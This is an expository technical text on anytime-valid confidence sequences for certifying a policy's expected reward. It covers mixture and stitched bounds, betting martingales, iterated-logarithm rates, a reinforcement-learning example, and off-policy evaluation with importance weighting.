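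The choice of ρ does not have to be precise. Howard and colleagues calculate that with α = 0.05 the ratio is about 3.0 at its minimum and only 3.6 when the experiment has run for 100 times as long as planned. If the experiment stops at a hundredth of the planned v, the same formula gives a ratio of 8.9, so it is safer to tune the bound for a sample size at the low end of the plausible range.

A different mixture can tighten the bound at some sample sizes only by loosening it at others. Howard and colleagues prove that for any exact mixture boundary of this kind, some process satisfying the same assumption crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to α, so the boundary can't be lowered everywhere without exceeding the error allowance. Bounds from mixtures that put more weight on very small bets shrink at the faster iterated-logarithm rate, as do stitched bounds, which divide time into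 periods.

These methods predate their use in online experiments and machine learning. Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s compare two fully specified hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, which is a nonnegative martingale if the first hypothesis is true. Testing against one fixed alternative corresponds to choosing one λ, so an interval built from Wald's test has the same defect as the straight line. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, initially for the mean of normal data. Robbins and his colleagues then developed the method of mixtures in a series of papers. Robbins observed in a 1970 paper that the normal version of Wald's test needs only tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, which is why the same formulas work for bounded rewards.

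### Betting on bounded rewards

The exponential games are slightly unfavourable even when m is the true mean, and these losses make the bound wider than it needs to be. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace them with a fair game. In the game against m, the wealth after t trials is

K(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m)).

If the mean is m, each factor has an expected value of 1. The gambler can choose a new λ before each trial, using the rewards so far. For a lower bound, the gambler bets only that the mean is above m, so each λ lies between 0 and 1/m. At 1/m, a reward of 0 would wipe out the gambler's entire wealth.

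In the earlier example with draws of ±1, a fair bet of 0.46 multiplies the wealth by 1.46 after a draw of +1 and by 0.54 after a draw of −1. The exponential bet with λ = 0.5 gave 1.455 and 0.535, so the fair bet leaves the gambler with more wealth after either draw. Similarly, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, suitable constant bets make the betting interval tighter than Hoeffding's on any data once the sample size reaches 40 ln(2/α), which is 148 trials at α = 0.05. They also prove that every martingale test for the mean of bounded data has the form of K(m). *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are themselves special cases of betting.

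Suppose a candidate's first six rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The tester sets α = 0.05 and decides beforehand to stake three quarters of the wealth in every round, so λ = 0.75/m. A reward of X multiplies the wealth by 0.25 + 0.75X/m. In the game against m = 0.5, the first reward gives a factor of 0.25 + 1.35 = 1.60 and the second gives 0.25 + 1.20 = 1.45, so the wealth after two trials is 2.32.

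| Trial | Reward | Wealth against m = 0.3 | Wealth against m = 0.5 | Wealth against m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.63 | 2.32 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15.47 | 4.06 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 30.94 | 5.28 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 77.34 | 8.44 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 174.02 | 12.24 | 2.39 |

The wealth against 0.3 passes 20 at the fourth trial, so the tester rules out 0.3. The other two values are still possible. The wealth decreases as m increases, so the tester can find the certified reward by searching between 0.3 and 0.5 for the m at which the wealth is 20. After six trials, the certified reward is 0.454. Hoeffding's bound would subtract 0.500 from the sample mean of 0.85 to give a certified reward of only 0.350, and it would hold only for a single look.

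If the seventh reward were 0.1, the wealth against 0.45 would fall from 20.8 to 8.7. The tester could still claim a lower bound of 0.454, because a value stays ruled out once the wealth against it has reached 20. With probability at least 95%, the wealth against the true mean never reaches 20, so the tester can keep the highest lower bound so far.

A tester who only wants to know whether a candidate meets a requirement can play a single game. If the required reward is 0.70, the tester bets against m = 0.70 and passes the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate's expected reward is 0.70 or less, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the probability of a false pass is at most 5%. In the example, the wealth after six trials is 2.39, so the tester needs more data. The reciprocal of the highest wealth so far, here 0.42, is a p-value that is valid whenever the tester checks it.

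The wealth in this game is an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time. The null hypothesis here is that the candidate does not exceed the requirement. Every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales. A nonnegative process is an e-process if, for each reward distribution the null hypothesis allows, some supermartingale starting at 1 is always at least as large as the process, even if that supermartingale differs between distributions. E-processes that are not supermartingales are useful for broad null hypotheses against which no single supermartingale can provide evidence.

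### Why low variance helps

The exponential process charges each trial for the largest variance that a reward between 0 and 1 could have. This maximum of 1/4 occurs only when the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the betting game, the cost depends on the rewards themselves. For small bets,

ln(1 + λ(X − m)) ≈ λ(X − m) − λ²(X − m)²/2,

so the gambler pays for the squared differences that actually occur. When these are small, it is worth making larger bets, and the wealth against a wrong m grows faster.

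If the candidate's true mean is μ and its variance is σ², the best constant bet is approximately (μ − m)/(σ² + (μ − m)²), and the logarithm of the wealth grows by about (μ − m)²/(2(σ² + (μ − m)²)) per trial. For a candidate with a true mean of 0.74, a requirement of 0.70 and a reward standard deviation of 0.2, this growth is 0.019 per trial, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 160 trials. The exponential process grows by at most 0.0032 per trial and takes about 940. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.44 and betting still takes about 765 trials, so the gain is much smaller. These figures assume that the tester knows the best bet from the start. Estimating it from the rewards so far takes additional trials.

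An empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence gets most of the same benefit from an explicit formula. Before each trial, the tester predicts the reward, for example by using the mean of all previous rewards, and then records the squared error of the prediction. If X̂ᵢ is the prediction for trial i, the bound is

certified reward = [ Σ λᵢXᵢ − ln(1/α) − Σ g(λᵢ)(Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² ] / Σ λᵢ,

where g(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ, which is close to λ²/2 when λ is small, and each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Better predictions give a tighter bound, but the bound is valid even if the predictions are poor. Howard and colleagues, who proved an earlier version, suggest that a tester could base the predictions on trends, seasonal patterns or a machine-learning model.

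In large samples, the squared errors give a close estimate of the true variance, so the tester doesn't need to know it beforehand. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that for a two-sided interval tuned to n trials, the half-width approaches σ√(2 ln(2/α)/n), where σ is the true standard deviation. This equals Hoeffding's half-width when σ is 0.5, its maximum, and is one fifth of that when σ is 0.1.

In their simulations, the betting sequence was about as wide as the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein versions for rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability, but narrower than both for a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The betting interval does not have to be symmetric around the sample mean, so it can also benefit from skewness. The published curves average only five random draws per setting, which is enough to support the ranking but not to estimate the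 advantage precisely.

The empirical-Bernstein formula is also quick to compute. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found it over 500 times faster than a mixture version by Howard and colleagues, which has similar width but requires a numerical search at every step. Betting requires computing the wealth for each mean in a grid of possible means, but one of their strategies took only a quarter of a second on a laptop for 1,000 observations and 1,000 means.

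### What the guarantee assumes

The tester must choose each bet before seeing the reward it applies to. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tester plays the game against the true mean of 0.5. A tester who sets λ after seeing each reward can choose +2 when it is 1 and −2 when it is 0. The wealth then doubles every time and reaches 32 after five trials, so the tester is certain to rule out the true mean.

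Choosing a single best λ after the experiment is a less obvious form of the same mistake. For the observed S, λ = S/v maximises exp(λS − λ²v/2) and gives a wealth of exp(S²/(2v)). This reaches 1/α when S equals √(2v ln(1/α)), which is Hoeffding's one-look bound. Using this bound at every look eventually leads to a false exclusion, as in the simulations of repeated looks. The mixture bound avoids this with the extra term ln((v+ρ)/ρ) under the square root, which compensates for not knowing the best λ in advance. The tester must also set ρ before seeing the data.

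The choice of λ may depend on past rewards. One of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's strategies finds the λ that would have been best for the first t − 1 trials and uses it for trial t. A bad choice affects only how quickly the wealth grows, and the guarantee still holds.

The second requirement is that the next reward's expected value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the mean under test. The rewards don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution. An adversary could even choose a new distribution before every trial, after seeing the tester's bets, as long as the mean stayed the same. But the requirement fails if users tire of a recommendation policy or if the tester discards some trials after seeing their results.

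If the mean changes over time, Howard and colleagues' empirical-Bernstein sequence still covers the average of the expected rewards up to the present trial. The tester must then report the latest bound, not the highest so far, because that average can change with each trial. A high average over past trials does not guarantee a high expected reward on the next one.

The tester also needs to know something about extreme rewards in advance. All the formulas above use a known range or, for the exponential process, a known limit on how heavy the tails are. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* requires only a known upper limit on the variance, and extends the method to data with infinite variance if the tester can limit a lower moment. With no such limit, inference about the mean is impossible, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could still change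 the mean by any amount. A betting lower bound needs only the lower end of the range, since 1 + λ(X − m) cannot become negative if X is at least 0 and λ is at most 1/m. This is useful for importance-weighted data, which can include very large values.

Putting a variance estimated from the data into the normal-mixture formula gives a bound with no coverage guarantee. Howard and colleagues included this shortcut in their simulations. One of their distributions equals −1.408 or 1 with probability 0.495 each and 20 with probability 0.01. Its mean is almost zero and its standard deviation is 2.3. In 37% of samples of 100 draws, the value 20 never appears. The draws in those samples have a mean near −0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the tester underestimates both the mean and the uncertainty. If the signs were reversed, so that the rare outcome was a large loss, the same mistake would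 make a dangerous policy look better than it is.

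## Iterated-logarithm bounds and the reward each method certifies

A normal-mixture bound subtracts from the sample mean an amount that shrinks in proportion to √((log t)/t), slightly slower than the 1/√t of a bound for a single look. The amount a stitched bound subtracts eventually shrinks faster than the mixture's. The law of the iterated logarithm limits how fast this amount can shrink for any bound that holds at all times, and it is also why fixed-sample intervals fail if a tester keeps looking. The error allowance α again covers one candidate and every look at its data.

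### The law of the iterated logarithm

Let S be the sum of t independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. As Koolen (2017), in *A Quick and Dirty Finite Time Law of the Iterated Logarithm Result*, states the law, with probability 1

lim sup S / √(t ln ln t) = √2.

S crosses a curve slightly above √(2t ln ln t) only a finite number of times, but it keeps crossing a slightly lower curve forever. The standard deviation of S is √t, so by this law the largest deviations are about √(2 ln ln t) standard errors. This equals 2.1 at 10,000 draws, 2.3 at a million and 2.5 at a billion.

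The iterated-logarithm curve, √(2 ln ln t) standard errors after t draws, grows extremely slowly. It reaches Hoeffding's bound for one look, √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors, when ln t = 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, that takes e²⁰ draws, or about 485 million. The normal approximation allows only 1.645 standard errors, which the curve reaches at about 48 draws. These figures are a rough guide to how long each interval stays reliable under repeated looks. The law describes only the limit, so it gives no error rate for any finite number of draws.

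A tester needs a curve of similar shape with a known error rate from the first draw onwards.

### Stitching

The straight-line boundary from the previous section holds at all times but is tight only near one sample size. A stitched bound uses a different line for each period. The formulas are simplest if the tester doubles the rewards, so that the rewards lie between 0 and 2 and v equals t. The tester must then halve the deduction to return to the original scale.

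Howard and colleagues divide time into periods that grow geometrically. If each period is twice as long as the one before, period k runs from 2ᵏ up to 2ᵏ⁺¹. The line for period k gets an error share of α/h(k), where

h(k) = 3.106 × (k+1)^1.4.

The number 3.106 is the sum of 1 + 1/2^1.4 + 1/3^1.4 + …, so the shares add up to α over infinitely many periods.

Each line has the form r/λ + λt/2, where r = ln(h(k)/α). The tester sets λ to √(2r/c), where c = 2^(k+1/2) is the geometric midpoint of the period. The height of the line at time t is then

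√(rt/2) × ( √(c/t) + √(t/c) ).

At the midpoint, the sum in brackets is 2 and the height is √(2rt), which is Hoeffding's bound for a single look with the same error share. At either end of the period, the sum is 2.03 and the line is 1.5% higher than Hoeffding's bound there, so one line can cover the whole period with almost no loss of tightness.

To get a single formula, Howard and colleagues use the end-of-period height throughout and replace k with log₂ t, which is never smaller. With probability at least 1 − α, the true mean then always lies within

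sample mean ± 1.7 √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t ).

The factor 1.7 applies to the doubled rewards and becomes 0.85 for rewards between 0 and 1. The double logarithm appears because each period's error share depends on the period's number, which is about log₂ t.

Stitching applies a union bound to about log t periods instead of t separate looks, so the error share shrinks much more slowly as t grows. An experiment of 10,000 episodes (one episode is one trial of a policy) reaches its 14th period, one of a million its 20th, and one of a billion its 30th. At episode 10,000, the line in force has an error share of α/125. Under a schedule that gives look t a share of α/(t(t+1)), the share is about α/100,000,000. Inside the square root, these shares contribute 4.8 and 18.4.

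A tester could instead look only after 2, 4, 8, 16 episodes and so on, giving the kth look a share of α/(k(k+1)). With α = 0.05 and a two-sided Hoeffding bound, the deduction at episode 8,192 would be 0.0233. The stitched bound deducts 0.0232 there, and the tester can also look after every episode in between.

Koolen derives nearly the same bound from a mixture. He divides a gambler's initial stake among bets whose sizes fall geometrically, then replaces the total wealth with the wealth from the most successful bet. The total is at least as large as its largest part, so the resulting bound is valid but slightly loose. His boundary is √(2.07t ln((2 + log₂ t)²/δ)), which gives a deduction of 0.0218 at 10,000 episodes, compared with 0.0211 for Howard and colleagues' formula. A stitched bound therefore approximates a mixture, and computing the full mixture gives a narrower interval.

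Longer periods divide the error allowance into fewer shares, but each line fits worse at the ends of its period. Shorter periods and a slower decline in the shares can bring the leading factor from 1.7 down towards √2, the value in the law of the iterated logarithm, but they increase the constant term, which matters more at realistic sample sizes. Setting a very distant time limit reduces the deduction only slightly. Howard and colleagues calculate a boundary with the same error allowance that holds up to 10²⁰ episodes, and its deduction at episode 10,000 is 0.0204.

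### Why no bound can shrink faster

Farrell proved in 1964 that an interval valid at all times cannot shrink faster than √((log log t)/t) for exponential families, a class of distributions that covers normal data and rewards of 0 or 1. Duchi and Haque (2024) explain in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* that his argument depends on the special structure of those families. He first shows that the best estimator must be based on a particular summary of the data, then applies the law of the iterated logarithm to that summary.

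Duchi and Haque's own proof avoids this structure by turning estimation into an endless series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose that the true mean encodes a hidden sequence of binary digits, and that digit k shifts the mean by an amount proportional to 3⁻ᵏ. As the tester's interval narrows, it reveals more and more of the digits. But data from two very similar distributions is hard to tell apart. If the tester reads digit k after n observations, having read all earlier digits correctly, the average probability of getting it wrong is at least

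¼ exp(−Cn/9ᵏ),

where C is a constant that depends on the problem.

If the interval shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the tester would read digit k after a number of observations proportional to 9ᵏ. The exponent would then be the same for every digit, so each digit would have at least some fixed chance of error. These chances would sum to infinity, but a valid confidence sequence allows a total of at most α/(1 − α). The tester must therefore wait for about 9ᵏ log k observations, at least for infinitely many k. Since k is proportional to log n, the extra factor of log k is of order log log n. The argument resembles stitching in reverse, because each ninefold increase in the data creates a new opportunity for error, and the interval must be wide enough to keep the total chance of error within the limit.

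The proof also covers logistic regression, models with unknown parameters besides the one of interest, and the centre of a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. It establishes the rate but not the best constant. For normal data with standard deviation σ and α = 0.05, the half-width must be at least 0.49σ√((ln ln n)/n) infinitely often, while the stitched formula has a factor of 1.7 in place of 0.49. For intervals centred on the sample mean, the law of the iterated logarithm raises the minimum factor to √2, so stitched intervals are eventually about 20% wider than necessary.

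The limit must apply infinitely often, but not necessarily at the sample sizes a tester will reach, so a bound with a worse rate can be narrower throughout a real experiment.

### Rates compared

For rewards doubled as above, each deduction is a multiple of 1/√t. The multiple grows like √(4 ln t) when every look gets a separate share of α/(t(t+1)), like √(ln t) for the normal mixture, and like √(ln ln t) for the stitched bound. The mixture's deduction therefore approaches half that of the per-look bound as t grows. At practical sample sizes the ratio also depends on the constants, and a well-tuned mixture's deduction can be slightly less than half.

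Part of this advantage comes from the choice of schedule. Shares proportional to 1/((t+1) ln²(t+1)) shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum. They reduce the per-look multiple to about √(2 ln t), which approaches √2 times the mixture's as t grows. No schedule can do much better, because shares proportional to 1/t have an infinite sum.

The table shows each deduction as a multiple of the deduction for a single planned look at the same sample size, with a two-sided α of 0.05. The mixture has ρ = 1,000, which makes it tightest at about 8,200 episodes.

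| Episodes | Mixture | Stitched | Per-look share α/(t(t+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.01 | 1.47 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 2.45 |
| 1 million | 1.32 | 1.60 | 2.91 |
| 1 billion | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.50 |
| 1 trillion | 1.90 | 1.68 | 4.00 |

The stitched column changes so slowly that it would reach 2 only when the number of episodes had about 250 digits. The mixture has a worse rate, but its deduction is smaller than the stitched one from about 630 episodes to 1.2 billion. At 100 episodes the mixture has the largest deduction of the three, 0.409, compared with 0.254 for the per-look bound and 0.200 for the stitched bound. This mixture is therefore a poor choice for a tester who hopes to decide within the first few hundred episodes.

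### What each method certifies

Suppose a candidate averages 0.62 over 10,000 episodes and must reach 0.60. Each method has a two-sided α of 0.05, which leaves about 2.5% for errors in the lower bound, the only errors that can cause a false pass. The earlier examples allowed 5% for the lower bound, so the deductions for a single look are slightly larger here.

For the mixture, v + ρ is 11,000 and α²ρ is 2.5. The boundary is √(11,000 × ln(4,400)), or 303.8. Dividing by 10,000 and then by 2, to undo the doubling of the rewards, gives a deduction of 0.0152. For the stitched bound, ln ln(20,000) is 2.29 and 0.72 ln(208) is 3.84, so the deduction is 0.85 × √(6.14/10,000), or 0.0211. The other methods use Hoeffding's bound with the appropriate error share.

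If the average stays at 0.62, the last two columns of the table show how long it takes to certify 0.60 for the candidate and how much reward the operator gives up in the meantime.

| Method | Deduction at 10,000 | Certified reward | Episodes to certify 0.60 | Reward forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed look | 0.0136 | 0.6064 | 4,600 | 92 |
| Mixture, ρ = 1,000 | 0.0152 | 0.6048 | 5,800 | 116 |
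| Ten planned looks | 0.0173 | 0.6027 | 7,500 | 150 |
| Stitched | 0.0211 | 0.5989 | 11,100 | 222 |
| 10,000 planned looks | 0.0254 | 0.5946 | 16,100 | 322 |
| A look after every episode, no limit | 0.0332 | 0.5868 | 30,400 | 608 |

After 10,000 episodes, the candidate passes with one look, ten planned looks or the mixture, and fails with the other three methods. The largest and smallest deductions differ by 0.0197. The mixture's deduction is below the largest by 92% of that difference, and the stitched bound's by 62%. With the mixture, the tester can check the results after every episode, for any number of episodes, and certify a reward only 0.0016 lower than with a single look planned for exactly this sample size.

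Planning ten looks is also reasonable here, as it was in the comparison of group-sequential designs. It has a smaller deduction than the stitched bound, but the tester must stop after the tenth look. The figure of 7,500 episodes assumes that a look falls at that point. With a look every 1,000 episodes, the candidate would pass at 8,000. Similarly, the figure of 16,100 episodes for 10,000 planned looks requires looks at least two episodes apart, because a tester who looks after every episode would run out of looks at episode 10,000.

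The forgone reward is calculated for a baseline that earns exactly 0.60 and handles one live episode for every test episode, so each episode of delay loses 0.02 in reward. If the baseline serves 100 live episodes for every test episode, the loss rises to 11,600 with the mixture and 60,800 with the per-look bound. A looser bound makes false passes rarer, but it also keeps an inferior policy in use for longer.

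Assuming that the average stays at 0.62 is unrealistic and favors the single look. If the candidate's true mean is 0.62, its sample mean after 4,600 episodes will be below 0.62 about half the time. The candidate then fails, and the tester has no error allowance left for another attempt. For rewards of 0 or 1, the tester must plan a single look at about 9,800 episodes to have a 90% chance of passing the candidate. With the mixture, at least half of such candidates pass by 5,800 episodes and at least 90% by 11,500. The mixture therefore needs up to 17% more episodes in an unlucky run but often finishes much earlier.

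All these figures also use the largest possible variance for a reward between 0 and 1. If the rewards vary less, the empirical-Bernstein and betting methods from the previous section would reduce every deduction that holds at all times.

### Choosing where the bound is tightest

Howard and colleagues describe how a tester determines the shape of a bound by choosing the sample size at which it is tightest and how quickly it loosens on either side. Straight-line bounds loosen fastest, mixtures much more slowly, and stitched bounds most slowly. A bound that loosens slowly can't be as tight at its best point, and Howard and colleagues consider mixtures a good compromise in practice.

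They reason that real experiments cover a limited range of sample sizes. Many online experiments run for at least a week, to include both weekdays and weekends, and very few last longer than 100 weeks, so the longest feasible experiment is rarely more than 100 times as long as the shortest. In their comparison of bounds tuned for 300 observations, the normal mixture was narrower than the bounds with the iterated-logarithm rate across about three orders of magnitude in sample size, which is a wider range than such an experiment needs.

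The next table gives the deductions for three mixtures, again with a two-sided α of 0.05, rewards between 0 and 1, and ρ set to the target number of episodes divided by 8.2.

| Tightest at | ρ | 100 episodes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes | 12 | 0.152 | 0.0513 | 0.0178 | 0.00208 |
| 1,000 episodes | 122 | 0.191 | 0.0480 | 0.0162 | 0.00194 |
| 10,000 episodes | 1,218 | 0.447 | 0.0605 | 0.0152 | 0.00178 |
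| One fixed look, for comparison | – | 0.136 | 0.0429 | 0.0136 | 0.00136 |

Aiming too low does far less harm than aiming too high, which is why the earlier advice was to tune for the low end of the plausible range.

A tester who cares about both ends of the range can also combine two mixtures, giving each half of the error allowance and always using whichever currently gives the higher certified reward. The combination is valid by the union bound. If one mixture is tuned for 100 episodes and the other for 10,000, the deductions at those points are 0.164 and 0.0164, each 8% larger than the smallest deduction a single mixture could achieve there.

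The earlier comparison between the mixture and stitching was somewhat unfair to stitching, because the formula with the factor 1.7 is not tuned for any particular sample size. Its first period starts at episode 1, so it uses much of its error allowance on sample sizes far too small for a decision. The general version lets the tester choose a starting time m, replaces ln ln(2t) with ln ln(2t/m) and keeps the boundary for S constant before m. Setting m to 5,000 reduces the deduction at 10,000 episodes from 0.0211 to 0.0173. Certifying 0.60 then takes about 6,900 episodes instead of 11,100. The mixture is still better at these sample sizes, but the tuned stitched bound overtakes it at about 150 million episodes, much earlier than the untuned one does.

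Even so, Howard and colleagues recommend stitching only when a simple formula is essential. For the iterated-logarithm rate they prefer a discrete mixture, which is easy to compute. It uses geometrically falling bet sizes, as Koolen does, but counts the wealth from all of them. The largest bet should suit the earliest time the tester might decide. The spacing between bet sizes affects only the calculation's accuracy, and Howard and colleagues found that making each bet about 9% smaller than the last worked very well.

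The discrete mixture in their comparison, tuned for about 10,000 observations, is at most twice as wide as the ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in time. That interval uses the normal approximation, which makes it narrower than Hoeffding's. For rewards with the maximum variance, its half-width after 10,000 episodes is 0.0098. The normal mixture's deduction of 0.0152 is 1.55 times as large, and the untuned stitched bound's deduction is 2.15 times as large.

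Howard and colleagues simulated an experiment that assigned each subject to treatment or control by a coin flip, and in which the method had to estimate the variance. Between 100 and 100,000 subjects, their empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence was again about twice as wide as the fixed-sample interval, which missed the true effect at many points in that range. They plotted only one simulated sequence, which illustrates the width well but is little evidence about error rates.

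### An example from reinforcement learning

Dann and colleagues built an iterated-logarithm bound into UBEV, the algorithm that learned faster than a version of UCBVI in the experiment described earlier. UBEV learns in episodes of H steps, choosing among A actions in each of S possible states. It estimates the reward and the value of the next state separately for every combination of state, action and step. After n observations of a combination, the uncertainty margin for its reward is

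√( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

where δ covers the whole run and ln ln n counts as zero for the smallest n. The margin for the next state's value is the same, multiplied by the number of steps remaining.

The algorithm needs a margin that holds at all times because it never stops learning. Many earlier algorithms fixed one ε in advance and guaranteed a limit on the number of episodes in which they would fall more than ε short of the best policy. They could stop using new data once their policy was good enough, so their margins had to hold for only a finite number of updates. Dann and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every ε at once, which they call Uniform-PAC. An algorithm with this guarantee must keep improving indefinitely, and its policies converge to the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

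The formula corrects for both kinds of repetition. The term 2 ln ln n covers repeated looks at one combination as its data accumulates. The factor SAH comes from an ordinary union bound over different combinations, each with its own unknown values. One of the test problems had 50 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, which makes 1,500 combinations and adds ln(1,500), or 7.3, to the expression inside the square root. Repeated looks at one combination add only 3.9 after 1,000 observations and 5.3 after a million. Most of the correction therefore comes from the number of combinations, even though the algorithm was designed around the iterated logarithm.

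Dann and colleagues note that a simpler method would also give a Uniform-PAC guarantee. The algorithm could assign the nth observation of each combination an error share proportional to δ/n², giving a margin of order √((ln n)/n). They knew of no algorithm that did this, and chose the iterated logarithm for its better rate. But they acknowledge that the constants in their bounds could be improved, and these constants still matter after a surprisingly large number of observations.

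For the problem with 1,500 combinations and δ = 0.1, UBEV's margin for a reward after 1,000 observations is 0.128. Hoeffding's bound, with the same total error divided in proportion to 1/n², gives 0.114. This simpler margin stays narrower until the algorithm has observed a combination about 70,000 times. After a million observations, UBEV's margin is 0.0042 and the simpler one is 0.0045.

The published experiment doesn't test this alternative. UBEV's faster learning is good evidence against margins that grow with the total number of episodes, although the published curves show a single run for each problem size. Dann and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with other random seeds. It remains unclear whether the iterated logarithm itself made learning faster, since a union bound over the observations of each combination would also have stopped the margins from widening.

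## Certifying a fixed policy from a growing log of data

In the examples so far, the tester ran the candidate to evaluate it. If the candidate is bad, the users or patients in the trial get worse outcomes. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating the candidate's expected reward from data logged under another policy, usually the baseline. The baseline stays in use while the log grows, and the tester can check after every new entry whether the candidate passes.

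The simplest setting is a contextual bandit, in which a system receives information about a user (the context), takes one action and observes one reward. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1. The error allowance α covers every look at the log for one candidate policy, except where several policies share it.

### Importance weighting

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two offers, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks. The baseline shows offer A with probability 0.8 and offer B with probability 0.2. The candidate would reverse these probabilities, so the baseline's log contains too many visits with A and too few with B. The tester corrects for this by multiplying each reward by an importance weight:

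w = (probability of the action under the candidate) / (probability of the action under the baseline).

The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The table applies these weights to a log of 1,000 visits.

| Offer | Visits | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 150 | 4 | 600 |

The weighted clicks add up to 700, so the candidate's estimated reward is 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the baseline. The estimate is right on average because the baseline's probability cancels out. If the baseline takes an action with probability h and the candidate takes it with probability π, the action contributes h × (π/h) × reward to the weighted average, which equals π × reward, the same as if the candidate were running. The tester needs the baseline's action probabilities but no model of how visitors behave.

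### Why large weights make range-based bounds useless

Suppose the candidate needs a certified reward of at least 0.60 to pass. A weighted reward can be anything from 0 to 4, so Hoeffding's deduction is four times as large as for an unweighted reward. With α = 0.05 and a single look at 1,000 visits, the deduction is 0.155. Subtracting it from the average weighted reward of 0.70 gives a certified reward of 0.545, so the candidate fails. If the tester had run the candidate for 1,000 visits and seen the same average, the deduction would have been 0.039 and the certified reward 0.661. The tester would need 16 times as many logged visits to get that smaller deduction from the log.

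Rare actions make the problem much worse. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. To estimate the effect of treating everyone, the tester must weight most treated patients by 5 and the high-risk ones by 1,000. Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible weight, however rarely it occurs, so reducing the deduction to 0.05 would take about 600 million patients, compared with 15,000 if the largest weight were 5.

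The weighted rewards vary much less than their range suggests. If one patient in 1,000 is high-risk, their standard deviation is at most about 2.4, while Hoeffding's bound allows for 500. A betting bound adapts to the variation in the data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies these methods to causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, likewise notes that the maximum weight directly multiplies the width of a Hoeffding-type bound but not the width of a betting bound.

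A log of 15,000 patients would probably contain no treated high-risk patients. A lower bound on the reward is still valid, because the missing rewards could only have raised the estimate. If the outcome were a harm, the absence of these patients would make the treatment look safer than it is. In that case, the tester should define the reward as 1 minus the harm and calculate a lower bound on that.

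### Betting on the weights as well as the rewards

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, adapted the betting construction to weighted data. In the game against a possible value v of the candidate's expected reward, each visit multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v),

where r is the reward. The gambler chooses λ₁ and λ₂ before each visit, using only past data. If v is the true value, wr has an expected value of v, so the second bet is fair. The first bet is always fair because the weights have an expected value of 1. In the example, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. As in the unweighted game, the certified reward is the lowest v against which the wealth has never reached 1/α.

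A bet on the weights cannot make money in the long run, but it can cancel some of the luck in the other bet. Suppose the baseline happens to show B to 230 visitors instead of 200, with the click rates unchanged. The estimated reward rises from 0.70 to 0.79, and the average weight rises from 1 to 1.11. The tester knows that the expected weight is 1, so part of the apparent improvement must be luck. If the gambler sets λ₁ = −vλ₂, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ₂w(r − v), and the extra B visits have much less effect.

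The next table shows roughly how many visits it takes for the wealth against 0.60 to reach 20 in this example. The betting figures assume the gambler uses the best constant λ₂ from the start, and the third row uses λ₁ = −0.60λ₂.

| Method | Visits needed to certify 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Running the candidate and betting on its rewards | 140 |
| Log, Hoeffding's bound with one planned look | 2,400 |
| Log, betting on rewards and weights | 430 |
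| Log, betting on weighted rewards only | 1,050 |

When the bet on the weights, λ₁, is negative, a visit with a very large weight and no reward can make the gambler's wealth negative. To prevent this, the tester must know the maximum weight and limit the bets accordingly. A gambler who bets only on wr − v can lose at most λ₂v, so that version works without a known maximum.

### Experiments with off-policy confidence sequences

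Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the coverage of their main algorithm, MOPE, on 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 entries each, with possible weights of 0, 0.5, 2 and 100 and a mean squared weight of 10. For such a log, even a single-look Hoeffding bound would deduct 0.39 from the final estimate. MOPE's coverage approached the nominal 95% from above. The version that bets only on weighted rewards is also valid, but it covered the true value more often than necessary, a sign that its intervals are wider than they need to be.

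MOPE saves computing time by using the same bet against every v and a simple approximation to the wealth. It processed 500,000 entries in 32 seconds. Choosing a separate bet for each of 200 values of v took nearly three hours and gave somewhat narrower intervals, but the difference was small except in the hardest of the four simulated settings.

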